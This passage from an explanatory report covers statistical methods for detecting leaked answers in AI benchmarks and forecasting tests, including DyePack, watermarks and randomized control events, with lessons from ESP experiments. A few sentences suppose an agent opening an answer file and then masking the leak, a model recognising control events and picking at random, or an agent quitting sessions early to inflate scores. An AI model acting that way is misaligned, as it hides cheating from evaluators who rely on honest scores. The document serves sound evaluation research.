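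This version also hides the original answer, because someone who sees only 19 can't tell whether the original was 18 or 20. Researchers who don't mind revealing the original answer can ask for it along with either "apple" or "orange", chosen at random, and the ceiling stays the same. If the model has to add a random number from a list of four, the ceiling drops to 25%.

Ishida and colleagues trained models on rewritten benchmarks and checked their scores with a binomial test, which gives the probability of scoring at least that high if the true success rate were 50%. The test detected contamination in various models and datasets. It detected contamination after fewer passes through the data in a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, than in one with 3 billion. The test could also detect training on a translation of the benchmark, more easily when the translation was in a language similar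 to the original.

They also tested whether the method detects leaks caused by repeated scoring. An automated program merged existing models and used their scores on a private test to look for better combinations. The merged models scored above 50%, although nobody had trained them on the answers. The team presented a later version of the method, *CapBencher*, at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

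### What the ceiling costs

A rewritten benchmark still has to show which models are better. Ishida and colleagues compared models' scores on the original and rewritten versions of nine benchmarks and reported a Kendall's tau of 0.96. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and if there are no ties, 0.96 means that the two versions put 98% of model pairs in the same order.

Individual scores become less precise, however. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of the questions, that each question has *k* equally likely published answers, and that wrong solutions never match by luck. The model's expected score is *a*/*k*, so the researcher multiplies the score by *k* to estimate *a*. With *n* questions, the variance of that estimate is

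*a*(*k* − *a*)/*n*

For a model that solves 80% of 400 questions, the standard error is 2 percentage points on the original benchmark, 4.9 with a 50% ceiling and 8 with a 25% ceiling. The loss of precision in this simple example is considerable, although Ishida and colleagues describe the variance of their own estimator as only slightly higher than for the original benchmark. They acknowledge that a very low ceiling makes it harder to track ability, though it tends to reveal contamination after less training.

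A ceiling is also poor at detecting memorization by weak models. A model that solves 60% of the questions and has memorized nothing scores about 30%. It could memorize more than a quarter of the published answers before its score reached 50%. Control events with even odds avoid this problem, because any guess is right half the time.

Benchmark creators could reduce the gap by counting only valid answers, which are 17 and 19 in the example. Half of a clean model's valid answers should match the published ones. If the weaker model has memorized 28% of 400 published answers, it will give about 285 valid answers, and about 198 of them will match, far more than half. This calculation requires knowing the original answers.

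### Marked questions with random target answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes marked questions into a benchmark before its release. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. Each marked question contains a particular phrase, such as "Trust your intuition—select one!", and its listed answer is an option chosen at random. A model trained on the benchmark can learn to choose that option whenever it sees the phrase.

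Cheng and colleagues first tried this with one phrase, using Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with up to ten options each. After the model was trained once on the test questions and answers, its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. In a version where marked questions replaced a tenth of the test, the share of marked questions on which it chose the target option rose from 9.2% to 97.5%.

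One phrase is not enough to accuse anyone, because a clean model may favor one option when it is uncertain, and that option has a one in ten chance of being the target. The model might then choose the target on hundreds of marked questions, but all of those matches would result from a single chance draw. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases and draw a target independently for each. They find the option that the model chooses most often with each phrase, then count the phrases for which that option is the target.

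Let *B* be the number of phrases and *K* the number of possible targets. The answers of a clean model don't depend on the draws, so its favorite option for each phrase can be treated as fixed. Each target then has a probability of 1/*K* of matching it, independently of the others. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least *t* matches is

Σ C(*B*, *i*) (1/*K*)ⁱ (1 − 1/*K*)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *t* to *B*

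where C(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*. With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of seven or more matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million. This calculation needs no assumptions about how clean models usually behave, because all the randomness comes from the draw.

The main experiments used five small open models and gave each one a single pass through the marked test. The table shows the results with eight phrases. The last column gives the probability that a clean model would have at least as many matches as the lowest-scoring contaminated model.

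| Training data | Matches, contaminated models | Matches, clean models | False-positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7–8 | 0–1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks | 8 | 0–1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca, a set of open-ended tasks | 4–8 | 0 | 0.50% |
| MMLU-Pro mixed with a larger dataset | 5–8 | 0–1 | 0.043% |

For Alpaca, which has no answer options, the targets were ways of starting the answer, such as "Thank you for your question!" Fixing the threshold for flagging a model before seeing any results would be better. With ten options, flagging every model with at least four matches out of eight would have caught all the contaminated models here, with a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each clean one. The published table gives this chance as 5.02%, but the formula gives 0.502%.

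That risk applies to one model at a time. When Cheng and colleagues used a single phrase on MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched the target. This may have been luck, but models that tend to give similar answers can also match the same target, like the radio listeners who sent in the same guesses.

The method can also miss contaminated models, because it works only if a model learns the link between phrase and target. Cheng and colleagues used a mixed dataset of 1.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) and did not have the computing power to test the method with 10 to 20 billion tokens of training data. The method also can't be used on benchmarks that were published without marked questions.

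### Watermarks in the wording

A watermark puts the secret in the wording of the questions instead of the answers. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase each question. For each new token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determined a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the researchers made the model more likely to choose a token from that half. The rephrased questions read normally but contain more green tokens than chance would produce. To test a model, the researchers fed it the questions and counted how often its most likely next token was green. A model that had not been trained on the rephrased questions should choose green tokens about half the time.

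The researchers trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, mixing in the watermarked benchmarks a fixed number of times. After four exposures, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. On a harder set with less text, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but the p-value was about 0.06. After eight exposures, accuracy was about 10 points higher on all three benchmarks, and the evidence was strong on each.

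To run their test, Sander and colleagues need access to the model's internal calculations or a developer willing to run it for them. A developer who wanted to cheat could evade the test by rephrasing the questions or by training the model only to produce the answers. The test also detects training on the questions, so a positive result doesn't by itself show that the model learned the answers.

A test that uses a secret random choice can still flag uncontaminated models too often if its chance level relies on another assumption. STAMP, an earlier method, compares how well a model predicts the published wording of each question with how well it predicts private rewordings. It assumes that an uncontaminated model predicts both equally well on average. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark MMLU, STAMP wrongly flagged uncontaminated models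 in up to 15.8% of trials at a threshold meant to allow 5%.

### What carries over to forecasting

A question about a real event has one correct outcome, so a researcher can't choose among several as Ishida and colleagues do. But the version with a random word could be adapted. In the example backtest, the researcher could draw "apple" or "orange" for each real question, store the word beside the real outcome, and ask the model to predict both the word and the event. An agent that opened the answer file could then read both. The instruction should ask for a prediction, because an agent asked for a random word might choose one at random even after seeing the file, which would hide the leak.

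A researcher who plans to publish a set of forecasting questions could borrow from DyePack to detect whether later models train on the set. The researcher could divide the 400 control events into 40 groups of ten, give each group its own phrase, and decide each group's ten outcomes with a single coin toss. A model trained on the set would get ten chances to learn each result, which should make the results easier to remember than 400 separate ones. But the test would have only 40 independent outcomes, so the researcher would have to count groups rather than questions.

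The main limitation of these methods is that they detect only models that have trained on the planted answers or on feedback from them. Those answers exist only in the benchmark and its copies, so the methods do not detect a model that learned an election result from newspaper articles or found it through a web search.

A clean result is hard to interpret even for the route that the planted answers cover. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that a valid p-value doesn't show how much exposure the test could have detected, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that detection can show a problem but can't rule one out.

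### The state of adoption in forecasting tests

A search of preprints and the web found no published AI forecasting test that includes randomized control events. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists the protections against leakage in 25 forecasting benchmarks. Some benchmarks limit the evidence to what was available at a past date, some use only questions about events that haven't happened yet, and one changes names and dates. None of the entries mentions outcomes drawn at random as a check. The questions in ForecastBench-Sim are about a simulated world, so their outcomes can't be in the news. But if forecasters can learn how that world works, its events test forecasting skill and can't serve as controls.

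Researchers currently look for leaks mainly by inspecting the evidence. For *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that gives models news about events, human experts found later information in 8.6% of the material from unchecked automated searches, and in 1.6% after two AI agents had cross-checked it. *OracleProto* bases its low leakage rate on a language model that flagged 137 of 10,000 search results. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. That result is still compatible with a leakage rate of about 0.3%, or some 30 missed leaks in the rest of the sample. Such audits also don't show whether the forecaster used the leaked information.

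An implausibly good score can also be a sign of leaked results. Tao and colleagues tested a Gemini model with date-filtered search results from Tavily and Exa, and its Brier scores were far better than the market's on live evidence. No model beat the market without leaked results. The market price is therefore a rough upper limit on accuracy without leaks, though a skilled forecaster could legitimately beat it.

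The closest existing controls in forecasting use real events that happened after a model's training ended. Gao and colleagues repeated their test for memorized outcomes on such events, such as share prices from 2024, where they expected to find no memorization. Zhang and Stadie used similar events to check the common practice of comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. They scored five models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half. An auditor could have mistaken this difference for leakage, although none of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data.

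These events can't leak through training, but a good forecaster can still predict them, so a high score on them doesn't necessarily indicate a leak. Random outcomes would remove that ambiguity because skill can't predict them. The forecasting designs described here, including the backtest with 400 control events, are proposals based on the benchmark methods and on negative controls in epidemiology. They are not established practice and have not been shown to detect leaks in a real forecasting test.

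## How guessers beat chance without any leak

The argument for control events also depends on setting the chance level correctly. If the researcher sets it too low, a model can beat it even though the draws were random and no outcome leaked. A model can also appear to beat chance if the researcher stops collecting results when its score happens to be high, or reports only some of the results.

### Four events, exactly two of them "yes"

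Researchers often want equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes. Suppose a researcher writes "yes" on two cards and "no" on two others, shuffles them, and uses them in turn to decide four control events. Each event has an even chance of being "yes". If the model must forecast all four before the researcher reveals any result, it will get two right on average, whatever it answers.

But suppose that the researcher announces each result before the next forecast. The model can then count the cards, and its best strategy is to name whichever outcome has more cards left:

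1. On the first event, its chance of being right is 1/2.
2. On the second, two of the three remaining cards show the outcome that hasn't come up yet, so its chance is 2/3.
3. On the third, its chance depends on the first two results. They differ with a probability of 2/3, which leaves one card of each kind and a chance of 1/2. Otherwise both remaining cards are the same and it can't go wrong. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.
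4. On the fourth, only one card is left, so it is certain to be right.

The expected total is 1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 17/6, or about 2.83 hits instead of 2.

If the researcher decides all 400 control events in blocks of four like this, the model will average about 283 hits, more than eight standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance. If it gives the share of "yes" cards left as its probability, its average Brier score is about 0.16 instead of 0.25. It uses only the announced results, which are legitimate information.

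A model can benefit without keeping count of the results in each block. The habit of expecting too many switches, a mistake with a real coin, helps here because the next result in a block differs from the previous one two thirds of the time. A forecaster who always predicts the opposite of the last result gets about 250 of the 400 events right.

A model that is allowed to skip questions can get a perfect score by answering only when the earlier outcomes in a block determine the next one. They always determine the last outcome, and they determine the third if the first two were the same. The model will then answer about 133 questions.

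### The 25-card deck

The same problem arose in tests of extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to gain information without the known senses. The usual test used a deck of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols. Someone looked at the cards one by one while a subject guessed each symbol. In *The Analysis of Sequential Experiments with Feedback to Subjects*, Diaconis and Graham (1981) calculated the expected number of hits under the best guessing strategy for different kinds of feedback.

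| Deck | No feedback | Told only "right" or "wrong" | Shown each card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, three symbols | 3 | 4.26 | 4.79 |
| 25 cards, five symbols | 5 | 6.63 | 8.65 |

A subject who sees each card after guessing does best by naming the symbol with the most cards left. If the subject is told only "right" or "wrong", the best strategy is much harder to find, and naming the most likely symbol is not always best. Calculating the figure of 6.63 took 15 hours on a computer of the time. In a later paper, Diaconis et al. proved that if each symbol appears on the same fixed number of cards, being told "right" or "wrong" adds only a limited number of hits, however many symbols the deck has. If the subject sees each card after guessing, the expected score keeps growing as symbols are added.

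For a yes-or-no question, the two kinds of feedback are the same, because "wrong" also reveals the outcome. If *k* events are "yes" and *k* are "no", the best strategy expects

*k* + ½(4ᵏ / C(2*k*, *k*) − 1)

hits, where C(2*k*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* events are "yes". With *k* = 2, this gives 17/6. With *k* = 200, it gives about 212. Balancing the 400 control events as a single set therefore does much less damage than balancing them in blocks of four, because most forecasts come when the remaining outcomes are still close to even.

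### Skill scoring

A researcher who has already run a test with a balanced set and feedback can still analyze it properly. Diaconis and Graham give an example with ten red and ten black cards. The subject learned after each guess whether it was right, and scored 14 out of 20. If the guesses were like independent coin tosses, luck would produce at least 14 hits 5.8% of the time. But someone who counts the cards well can expect about 12.3 hits rather than 10.

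Comparing every score with 12.3 would be too strict, because a subject who really had other information, but ignored the feedback, might not exceed it. Diaconis and Graham instead calculate how likely each guess was to be right, given what the subject knew at that moment. Let *p*ᵢ be that probability for guess *i*, and let *Z*ᵢ be 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. The skill score is

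*S* = Σ (*Z*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

For example, the subject guessed black for the second card. The first card had been black, so 9 of the remaining 19 were black and *p*₂ was 9/19. The 20 probabilities add up to 11.05, so the skill score is 14 − 11.05 = 2.95. Dividing this score by √(20/4) gives 1.32 standard deviations, and luck alone would produce a result at least that high about 9% of the time.

Without a leak, the skill score averages zero for every strategy, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the subject chose the guesses. But a guess adds nothing to the score when earlier feedback has already determined the answer, which makes about a third of the control events in the blocks of four useless for detecting a leak.

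A simpler method is to draw each outcome independently, as if putting the card back and reshuffling the deck every time, so that earlier results don't help predict later ones. The 400 events may include 187 or 211 "yes" outcomes, but any guess still has a 50% chance of being right. A researcher who needs exact balance should keep every result secret until the model has made its last forecast, or recompute the chance level from what the model knew before each forecast.

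### Predictable treatments in clinical trials

Doctors who run medical trials face the same choice between balance and unpredictability. They want similar numbers of patients on each treatment, but the people who admit patients should not know which treatment comes next. Keeping this secret is called allocation concealment.

Diaconis et al. describe a trial that assigns 100 patients to four treatments by dealing from a shuffled deck with 25 cards for each treatment. Hospital staff who see which treatments earlier patients received can guess the next one. If they have strong opinions about the treatments, they may declare a sickly patient ineligible to keep that patient out of a particular group. The statisticians Blackwell and Hodges, and later Efron, studied how much bias such guesses could cause.

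Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an old one in blocks of four patients, two on each drug. The drugs work equally well. Of the patients who arrive, 30% are sickly and have a 40% chance of recovery, while the others have an 80% chance. The staff believe in the new drug and turn away sickly patients whenever they expect the next patient to get it. They guess that the next drug will be the one given less often so far in the block, and guess at random when the two are tied. Their guesses are right 17 times out of 24, or about 71% of the time.

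Only about 9% of the patients who get the new drug are then sickly, compared with 21% of those who get the old one. The recovery rate is 76.5% with the new drug and 71.5% with the old one, so the new drug appears five percentage points better. Sealed envelopes would not prevent this, because the staff guess the next treatment from the earlier treatments and the size of the blocks, without looking at the next card. If an independent coin toss decided each treatment, the staff would guess right half the time and the two groups would have the same expected share of sickly patients.

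### Bem's experiments on precognition

Parapsychologists have spent more than a century testing people on random outcomes, recording scores above chance and arguing about their causes. Precognition is the supposed ability to know a future event that nobody could have inferred. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on precognition and related effects, eight of which gave statistically significant results.

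In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture. When the picture was erotic, they chose correctly in 828 of 1,560 trials, or 53.1%, compared with the 780 expected by chance (p = 0.01). With other pictures, they did no better than chance. The same 53.1% hit rate on 400 control events would give only 212 hits, which could easily be luck, but it is harder to attribute to luck in 1,560 trials.

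Bem's ninth experiment had the largest effect. Participants saw 48 words and typed all they could remember. The computer then picked 24 of the words at random for them to practice. Bem found that they had remembered more of the words they were going to practice later. Ritchie, Wiseman and French repeated this experiment in *Failing the Future* (2012), with 50 people at each of three universities, after registering their plans in advance. They used Bem's software and almost the same procedure, and found no effect in any of the three groups or in all three combined.

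### Optional stopping, selective reporting and flexible analysis

Optional stopping means ending a test when the results look good. Suppose that a researcher checks the score after every 80 of the 400 control events, and stops as soon as it differs from 50% by enough to give a p-value below 0.05. Without any leak, this produces a false alarm about one time in seven, instead of one in twenty. The risk keeps rising with more checks. (Researchers can stop early safely if they use a test designed for it.)

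Optional stopping also affects the size of reported effects. A score must reach about 60% to be significant after 100 events, but only 55% after 400, so tests that stop early tend to show larger effects. Ritchie and colleagues note that critics found this pattern in Bem's experiments, where studies with more participants had smaller effects. This doesn't prove that anyone stopped early, because the same pattern can appear when researchers publish small studies only if they succeed.

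A participant can cause a similar problem by leaving when ahead. Suppose many people guess a coin toss, stop if they are right, and guess once more if they are wrong. Half of them finish with a hit rate of 100%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 0%, so the average of their hit rates is 62.5%. But 100 people will make about 150 guesses and get about 75 right, so the hit rate across all guesses is still 50%. An AI agent that can end a session early could inflate an average of session scores in the same way.

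Selective reporting means publishing successes and leaving out failures. If 20 researchers each run a fair test, the chance that at least one gets a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only that researcher publishes, readers can't tell how many others failed. A single researcher can also select among comparisons within one test. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Bem's software recorded details he didn't mention in his article, including participants' age, test anxiety and experience of meditation. It is unclear whether he looked for links between these details and the participants' scores.

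Judgment calls about individual answers can distort a result even when nobody picks among comparisons. In the word experiment, the person correcting misspelled words could see which ones were practice words. Bem acknowledged the fault but said the corrections made very little difference. Ritchie and colleagues had the corrections made by people who didn't know which words participants had practiced.

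### The Transparent Psi project

The Transparent Psi project, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023), repeated Bem's first experiment on a much larger scale. First, 29 experts, including Bem, agreed on the procedure. Of these, 15 interpreted the original results as ESP and 14 didn't. Ten laboratories then tested 2,115 participants, who made 37,836 guesses in trials with erotic pictures.

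The computer chose the correct curtain after each guess, independently of its earlier choices, so keeping count of those choices couldn't help participants guess. It took the pictures from a fixed set without repeats, but participants didn't have to guess the type of picture.

The researchers set five possible stopping points in advance, used stricter thresholds to account for repeated checks, and agreed to stop early only if four analyses supported the same conclusion. Their software sent the results directly to a public archive, which made it hard to remove or change anything unnoticed. Before collecting data, they registered the analysis and wrote a conclusion for every possible result. They also counted guesses from unfinished sessions.

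Participants were right 49.89% of the time, and the researchers ended the study at the first of the five stopping points. According to their simulations, the study had more than a 95% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51%. But with a true rate of 50.2%, more than half of the simulated studies wrongly supported chance. The result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as Bem's, but not against a much smaller one.

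### Replacing the guesser with a random number generator

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that ran the same test online with 26,483 participants. The studies also ran it without people, using a second random number generator to choose the curtains. The table shows results for trials with erotic pictures. In each study, people and the generator made the same number of guesses.

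| Study | Guesses | Participants' hit rate | Generator's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 49.98% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 50.17% |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 49.83% |

The planned analysis of the first study tested only for a hit rate above 50%, and gave a p-value of 0.979. After seeing the low score, the researchers tried an analysis that counted deviations in both directions, which gave a p-value of 0.042 on the same data. They registered the new analysis for a second study rather than treating this result as a finding. The second study gave a p-value of 0.013, and a third, for which they registered the same analysis, gave 0.496.

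Walleczek and colleagues could not identify the cause of the low score in the second study, but they consider a false positive or another flaw in the method more plausible than precognition. The combined results fit that view. With another group from the first study included, participants made 420,472 guesses and were right about 49.89% of the time. That is roughly 1.4 standard deviations below half, a gap that chance could easily produce.

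In that additional group, the computer hid the picture in half of the trials even when the participant had guessed correctly. This tested whether the procedure produced a false effect without the pictures. Among the trials with hidden pictures, those labeled erotic had a hit rate of 50.09%.

A random guesser helps check the software and the scoring. If the program counts some misses as hits, for example, the random guesser will probably score too high. But it can't detect every fault in the draw. A fair random guesser is right half the time even if the picture is always on the left, whereas a person who notices the pattern can be right every time. Walleczek and colleagues checked separately that the computer chose left and right equally often.

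A random guesser would also get only about 200 hits on the 400 control events in blocks of four, because it ignores the announced results. A researcher testing an AI model could add a few simple programs that use those results. One could always guess the opposite of the last result, and another could guess the outcome that has come up less often so far. If any of these programs beats the supposed chance level by more than luck can explain, the researcher has found a fault in the test without asking the model anything.

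### How proponents interpret the record

Proponents of ESP argue that many studies together show an effect that a single study may miss. Bem et al. combined 90 experiments and estimated an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 in Bem's original experiments. Their method, p-curve analysis, uses only statistically significant results, so leaving out failed experiments should not affect it directly.

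Combining studies doesn't remove faults within them, such as optional stopping or a choice among analyses. Kekecs and colleagues chose the curtain experiment partly because it had the largest average effect of Bem's types of experiment. The earlier analysis covered 14 such studies with 863 participants, fewer than half as many as the Transparent Psi project tested. That project used stricter controls and found no effect, which makes faults in the earlier studies a better explanation for their results than precognition.

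A note added in 2023 to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) treats the failed replication as indirect confirmation that questionable research practices produced Bem's results. That is plausible, but a failed replication can't show what happened during the original experiment, because results due to ordinary luck in some of the nine experiments would also be hard to repeat.

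Proponents also suggest that some people consistently guess above chance and others consistently below it, so that the two groups cancel out. Kekecs and colleagues tested this by comparing each participant's score on odd-numbered trials with their score on even-numbered ones. Consistently good and bad guessers would produce a positive correlation, but the correlation was only 0.026, which is consistent with no correlation at all. With 18 relevant trials per person, the test was not sensitive to small differences.

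Some proponents also suggest that a skeptical experimenter's psychic powers can suppress the effect. Walleczek and colleagues say there is no reliable evidence for this. No result can count against precognition if a high score supports it, a low score shows people using it to avoid the pictures, and a score at chance shows interference from the experimenter.

Low scores can also be a sign of a leak, as with the stories that conspicuously avoided a secret word. But a researcher using control events should decide before the test whether low scores will count, because adding them afterwards, with the same threshold in both directions, roughly doubles the risk of a false alarm.

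## Scoring control events and how many are needed

The Brier score detects leaks poorly, even when the researcher has set the chance level correctly, because it also penalizes overconfidence. A simple statistic separates leakage from overconfidence. The number of events needed then depends on how much leaks, how many outcomes each event can have, and whether the model's output distinguishes leaked answers from guesses.

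### Overconfidence and the Brier score

As before, let *f* be the forecast and *o* the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and let *p* be the known probability of "yes". If the model has no information about the outcome, its expected Brier score is

*p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

These are the chance level and the penalty from the earlier formula for the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the penalty the divergence. (They add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their Brier scores are twice as large, and their chance level for a fair coin would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.)

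A legitimate forecaster has no information about a control event that justifies a forecast other than *p*, so the second term measures unwarranted confidence. A model that gives every coin toss a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41. The second term doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the researcher can calculate it before opening a sealed draw.

A bad score on the control events is therefore not evidence of leakage. It doesn't rule out leakage either. For any single event,

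(*f* − *o*)² = (*o* − *p*)² + (*f* − *p*)² − 2(*f* − *p*)(*o* − *p*)

and only the last term depends on whether the forecast moved in the direction of the outcome. A model can gain a little from that term because of a leak and lose much more through overconfidence. The table compares three models on 400 coin tosses.

| Forecasts | Hits | Average Brier score | Sum of (*f* − *p*)(*o* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
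| Always 0.5 | – | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 for the outcome it picks | 200 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.9 for the outcome it picks | 230 | 0.35 | 12 |

The third model probably had information about some outcomes, but its Brier score is much worse than that of the first model, which had none.

### The leakage statistic

The sum in the last column is a better test for leaks:

*T* = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*o*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

An event adds to *T* if the forecast was on the correct side of *p* and subtracts from *T* if it was on the wrong side. Events count for more when the forecast was farther from *p*.

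Without leakage, *T* has a mean of zero, however the model chose its forecasts. Once the model has stated *f*, the factor *f* − *p* is fixed. The outcome is still 1 with probability *p*, so the expected contribution of the event is

(*f* − *p*)[*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − *p*)] = 0

As with the skill score for card guessing, this holds for any strategy, as long as *p* is the correct probability given all the information legitimately available to the model. The sum of terms that each have a mean of zero also has a mean of zero.

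The variance of a single term is (*f* − *p*)²*p*(1 − *p*). Each term averages zero whatever happened on earlier events, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

*V* = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Dividing *T* by √*V* gives a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations *T* is above zero. For the third model in the table, *V* is 400 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 16, so *z* is 12/4 = 3.0.

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid developed a more general version to test ordinary forecasts, according to *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011). They multiplied each difference between outcome and forecast by a weight chosen before the event, and showed that, under certain conditions, the standardized sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of events grows. One of their tests took the weights from a rival forecaster, and a large result favored the rival. In the test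 for leaks, the draw's probability *p* is the forecast under test and the AI model is the rival. The researcher knows *p*(1 − *p*) exactly for control events, whereas Lai and colleagues have to estimate it or replace it with its largest possible value, 1/4, because the true probabilities of real events are unknown.

The normal distribution is a poor approximation if only a few forecasts differ much from *p*. If the model made all its forecasts without feedback, the researcher can instead keep the forecasts, redraw all the outcomes 10,000 times with a computer, and count how often *T* is at least as high as in the real test.

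### When the model always states the true odds

If a model states exactly *p* every time, *T* and *V* are both zero and the test can't detect anything. A model with no leaked information should answer *p*, but a model that has seen the outcomes might do so too, perhaps because the question mentions a fair coin and 0.5 seems correct.

That is why the example backtest also makes the model pick an outcome. The standard deviation of 10 used in earlier sections is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a score of 230 gives

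*z* = (230 − 200)/10 = 3.0

Luck alone produces at least 230 hits out of 400 about once in 600 tests. If the model saw some outcomes and guessed the rest, the best estimate of the share it saw is 2 × (0.575 − 0.5), or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 25%.

A forced choice helps less when the odds are uneven, because the more likely outcome may remain the best pick even after a hint. It also fails if the model recognizes the control events and deliberately picks at random.

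The researcher may learn more from each event by scoring the probabilities behind the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, then usually chooses one at random according to those probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring these probabilities directly where possible, because the random choice adds noise. Suppose that a leak pushes a model slightly towards the right answer on 60% of the coin tosses and towards the wrong one on the others, so it always gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 or 0.48. If it chooses its answers at random with these probabilities, it will get only about 202 out of 400 right on average. If the researcher instead scores the probabilities as forecasts, the expected *T* is 0.8 and √*V* is 0.2, so *z* is about 4.

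Always taking the likelier answer works equally well here and gives about 240 hits. Miller advises against removing randomness this way just to make scores less noisy, because it can change the average score the researcher wants to measure. That objection is weaker for control events, where the chance level is one half however the answer is chosen.

### How many coin tosses

The required number of events depends on the smallest leak the researcher wants to detect, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a leak of that size. If a leak raises the hit rate from 0.5 to *h*, a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of events as

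*n* = [(*a* × 0.5 + *b*√(*h*(1 − *h*))) / (*h* − 0.5)]²

For a 5% risk of a false alarm, *a* is 1.96 if both high and low scores count (a two-sided test) and 1.645 if only high scores count (a one-sided test). For 80% power, *b* is 0.84. Detecting a hit rate of 55% with a two-sided test therefore takes

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497)/0.05]² ≈ 780

The example backtest has 400 control events, so it would miss a leak of this size about half the time. The table gives approximate numbers for leaks of other sizes, assuming some share of the outcomes leaked to the model and its answers on the rest are no better than chance.

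| Share of outcomes leaked | Hit rate | Events, one-sided | Events, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 67 | 85 |
| 10% | 55% | 620 | 780 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 2,500 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 62,000 | 78,000 |

Halving the size of the leak roughly quadruples the number of events needed. NIST also gives a small correction because hits come in whole numbers, which adds 20 events for a hit rate of 55%.

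Few researchers could run 62,000 control events, but that figure assumes that the model's forecasts don't reveal which outcomes it has seen. Suppose instead that the model gives a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05 for the outcomes it has seen and close to 0.5 for all the others. The researcher can decide in advance to report a leak if there are at least five such confident forecasts and all of them are right. An uninformed model would meet this criterion with a probability of at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%. With a 1% leak, about 670 coin tosses are enough for 80% power, because the model will probably have seen at least five of the outcomes. But a single confident mistake would make this test miss the leak, so a model that confidently recalls some outcomes wrongly needs a more tolerant test, such as *T*.

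Privacy researchers use a similar approach to find out how much a trained model reveals about its training data. They prepare special training examples, called canaries, and flip a fair coin to decide whether to include each one. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor uses the trained model to score each canary, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and skips the rest. The auditor then compares the number of correct guesses with a binomial distribution. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses this method to study which canaries make the best test. In a prediction test, the researcher could count hits only on the 50 events for which the model was most confident, provided the number 50 is part of the plan.

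### Events with many possible outcomes

Small leaks are hard to detect with coin tosses because so many guesses are right by luck. If three of 300 outcomes (1%) leak, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance, because guessing alone gives about 150 hits with a standard deviation of nearly 9.

The researcher can reduce the number of lucky hits by giving each event more possible outcomes. Suppose that a random draw selects one word from a list of 1,024 for each event, and the model has to name the word. Over 300 events, an uninformed model will average about 0.3 hits, whatever it guesses. The researcher raises the alarm if there are two or more. Without a leak, the probability of a false alarm is

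1 − (1023/1024)³⁰⁰ − 300 × (1/1024) × (1023/1024)²⁹⁹ ≈ 3.5%

With a 1% leak, the chance of a hit on each event rises from about 0.1% to 0.01 + 0.99/1024, or about 1.1%. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 84% that the alarm goes off. These 300 events do slightly better than 62,000 coin tosses would, with a lower risk of a false alarm.

The table shows how the number of outcomes matters when the test has 300 events and 1% of the answers leak. Each row uses the lowest threshold that keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%.

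| Possible outcomes per event | Hits expected by luck | Hits needed for an alarm | False-alarm risk | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 165 | 4.7% | 7% |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 3.8% | 11% |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 3.3% | 39% |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.5% | 84% |

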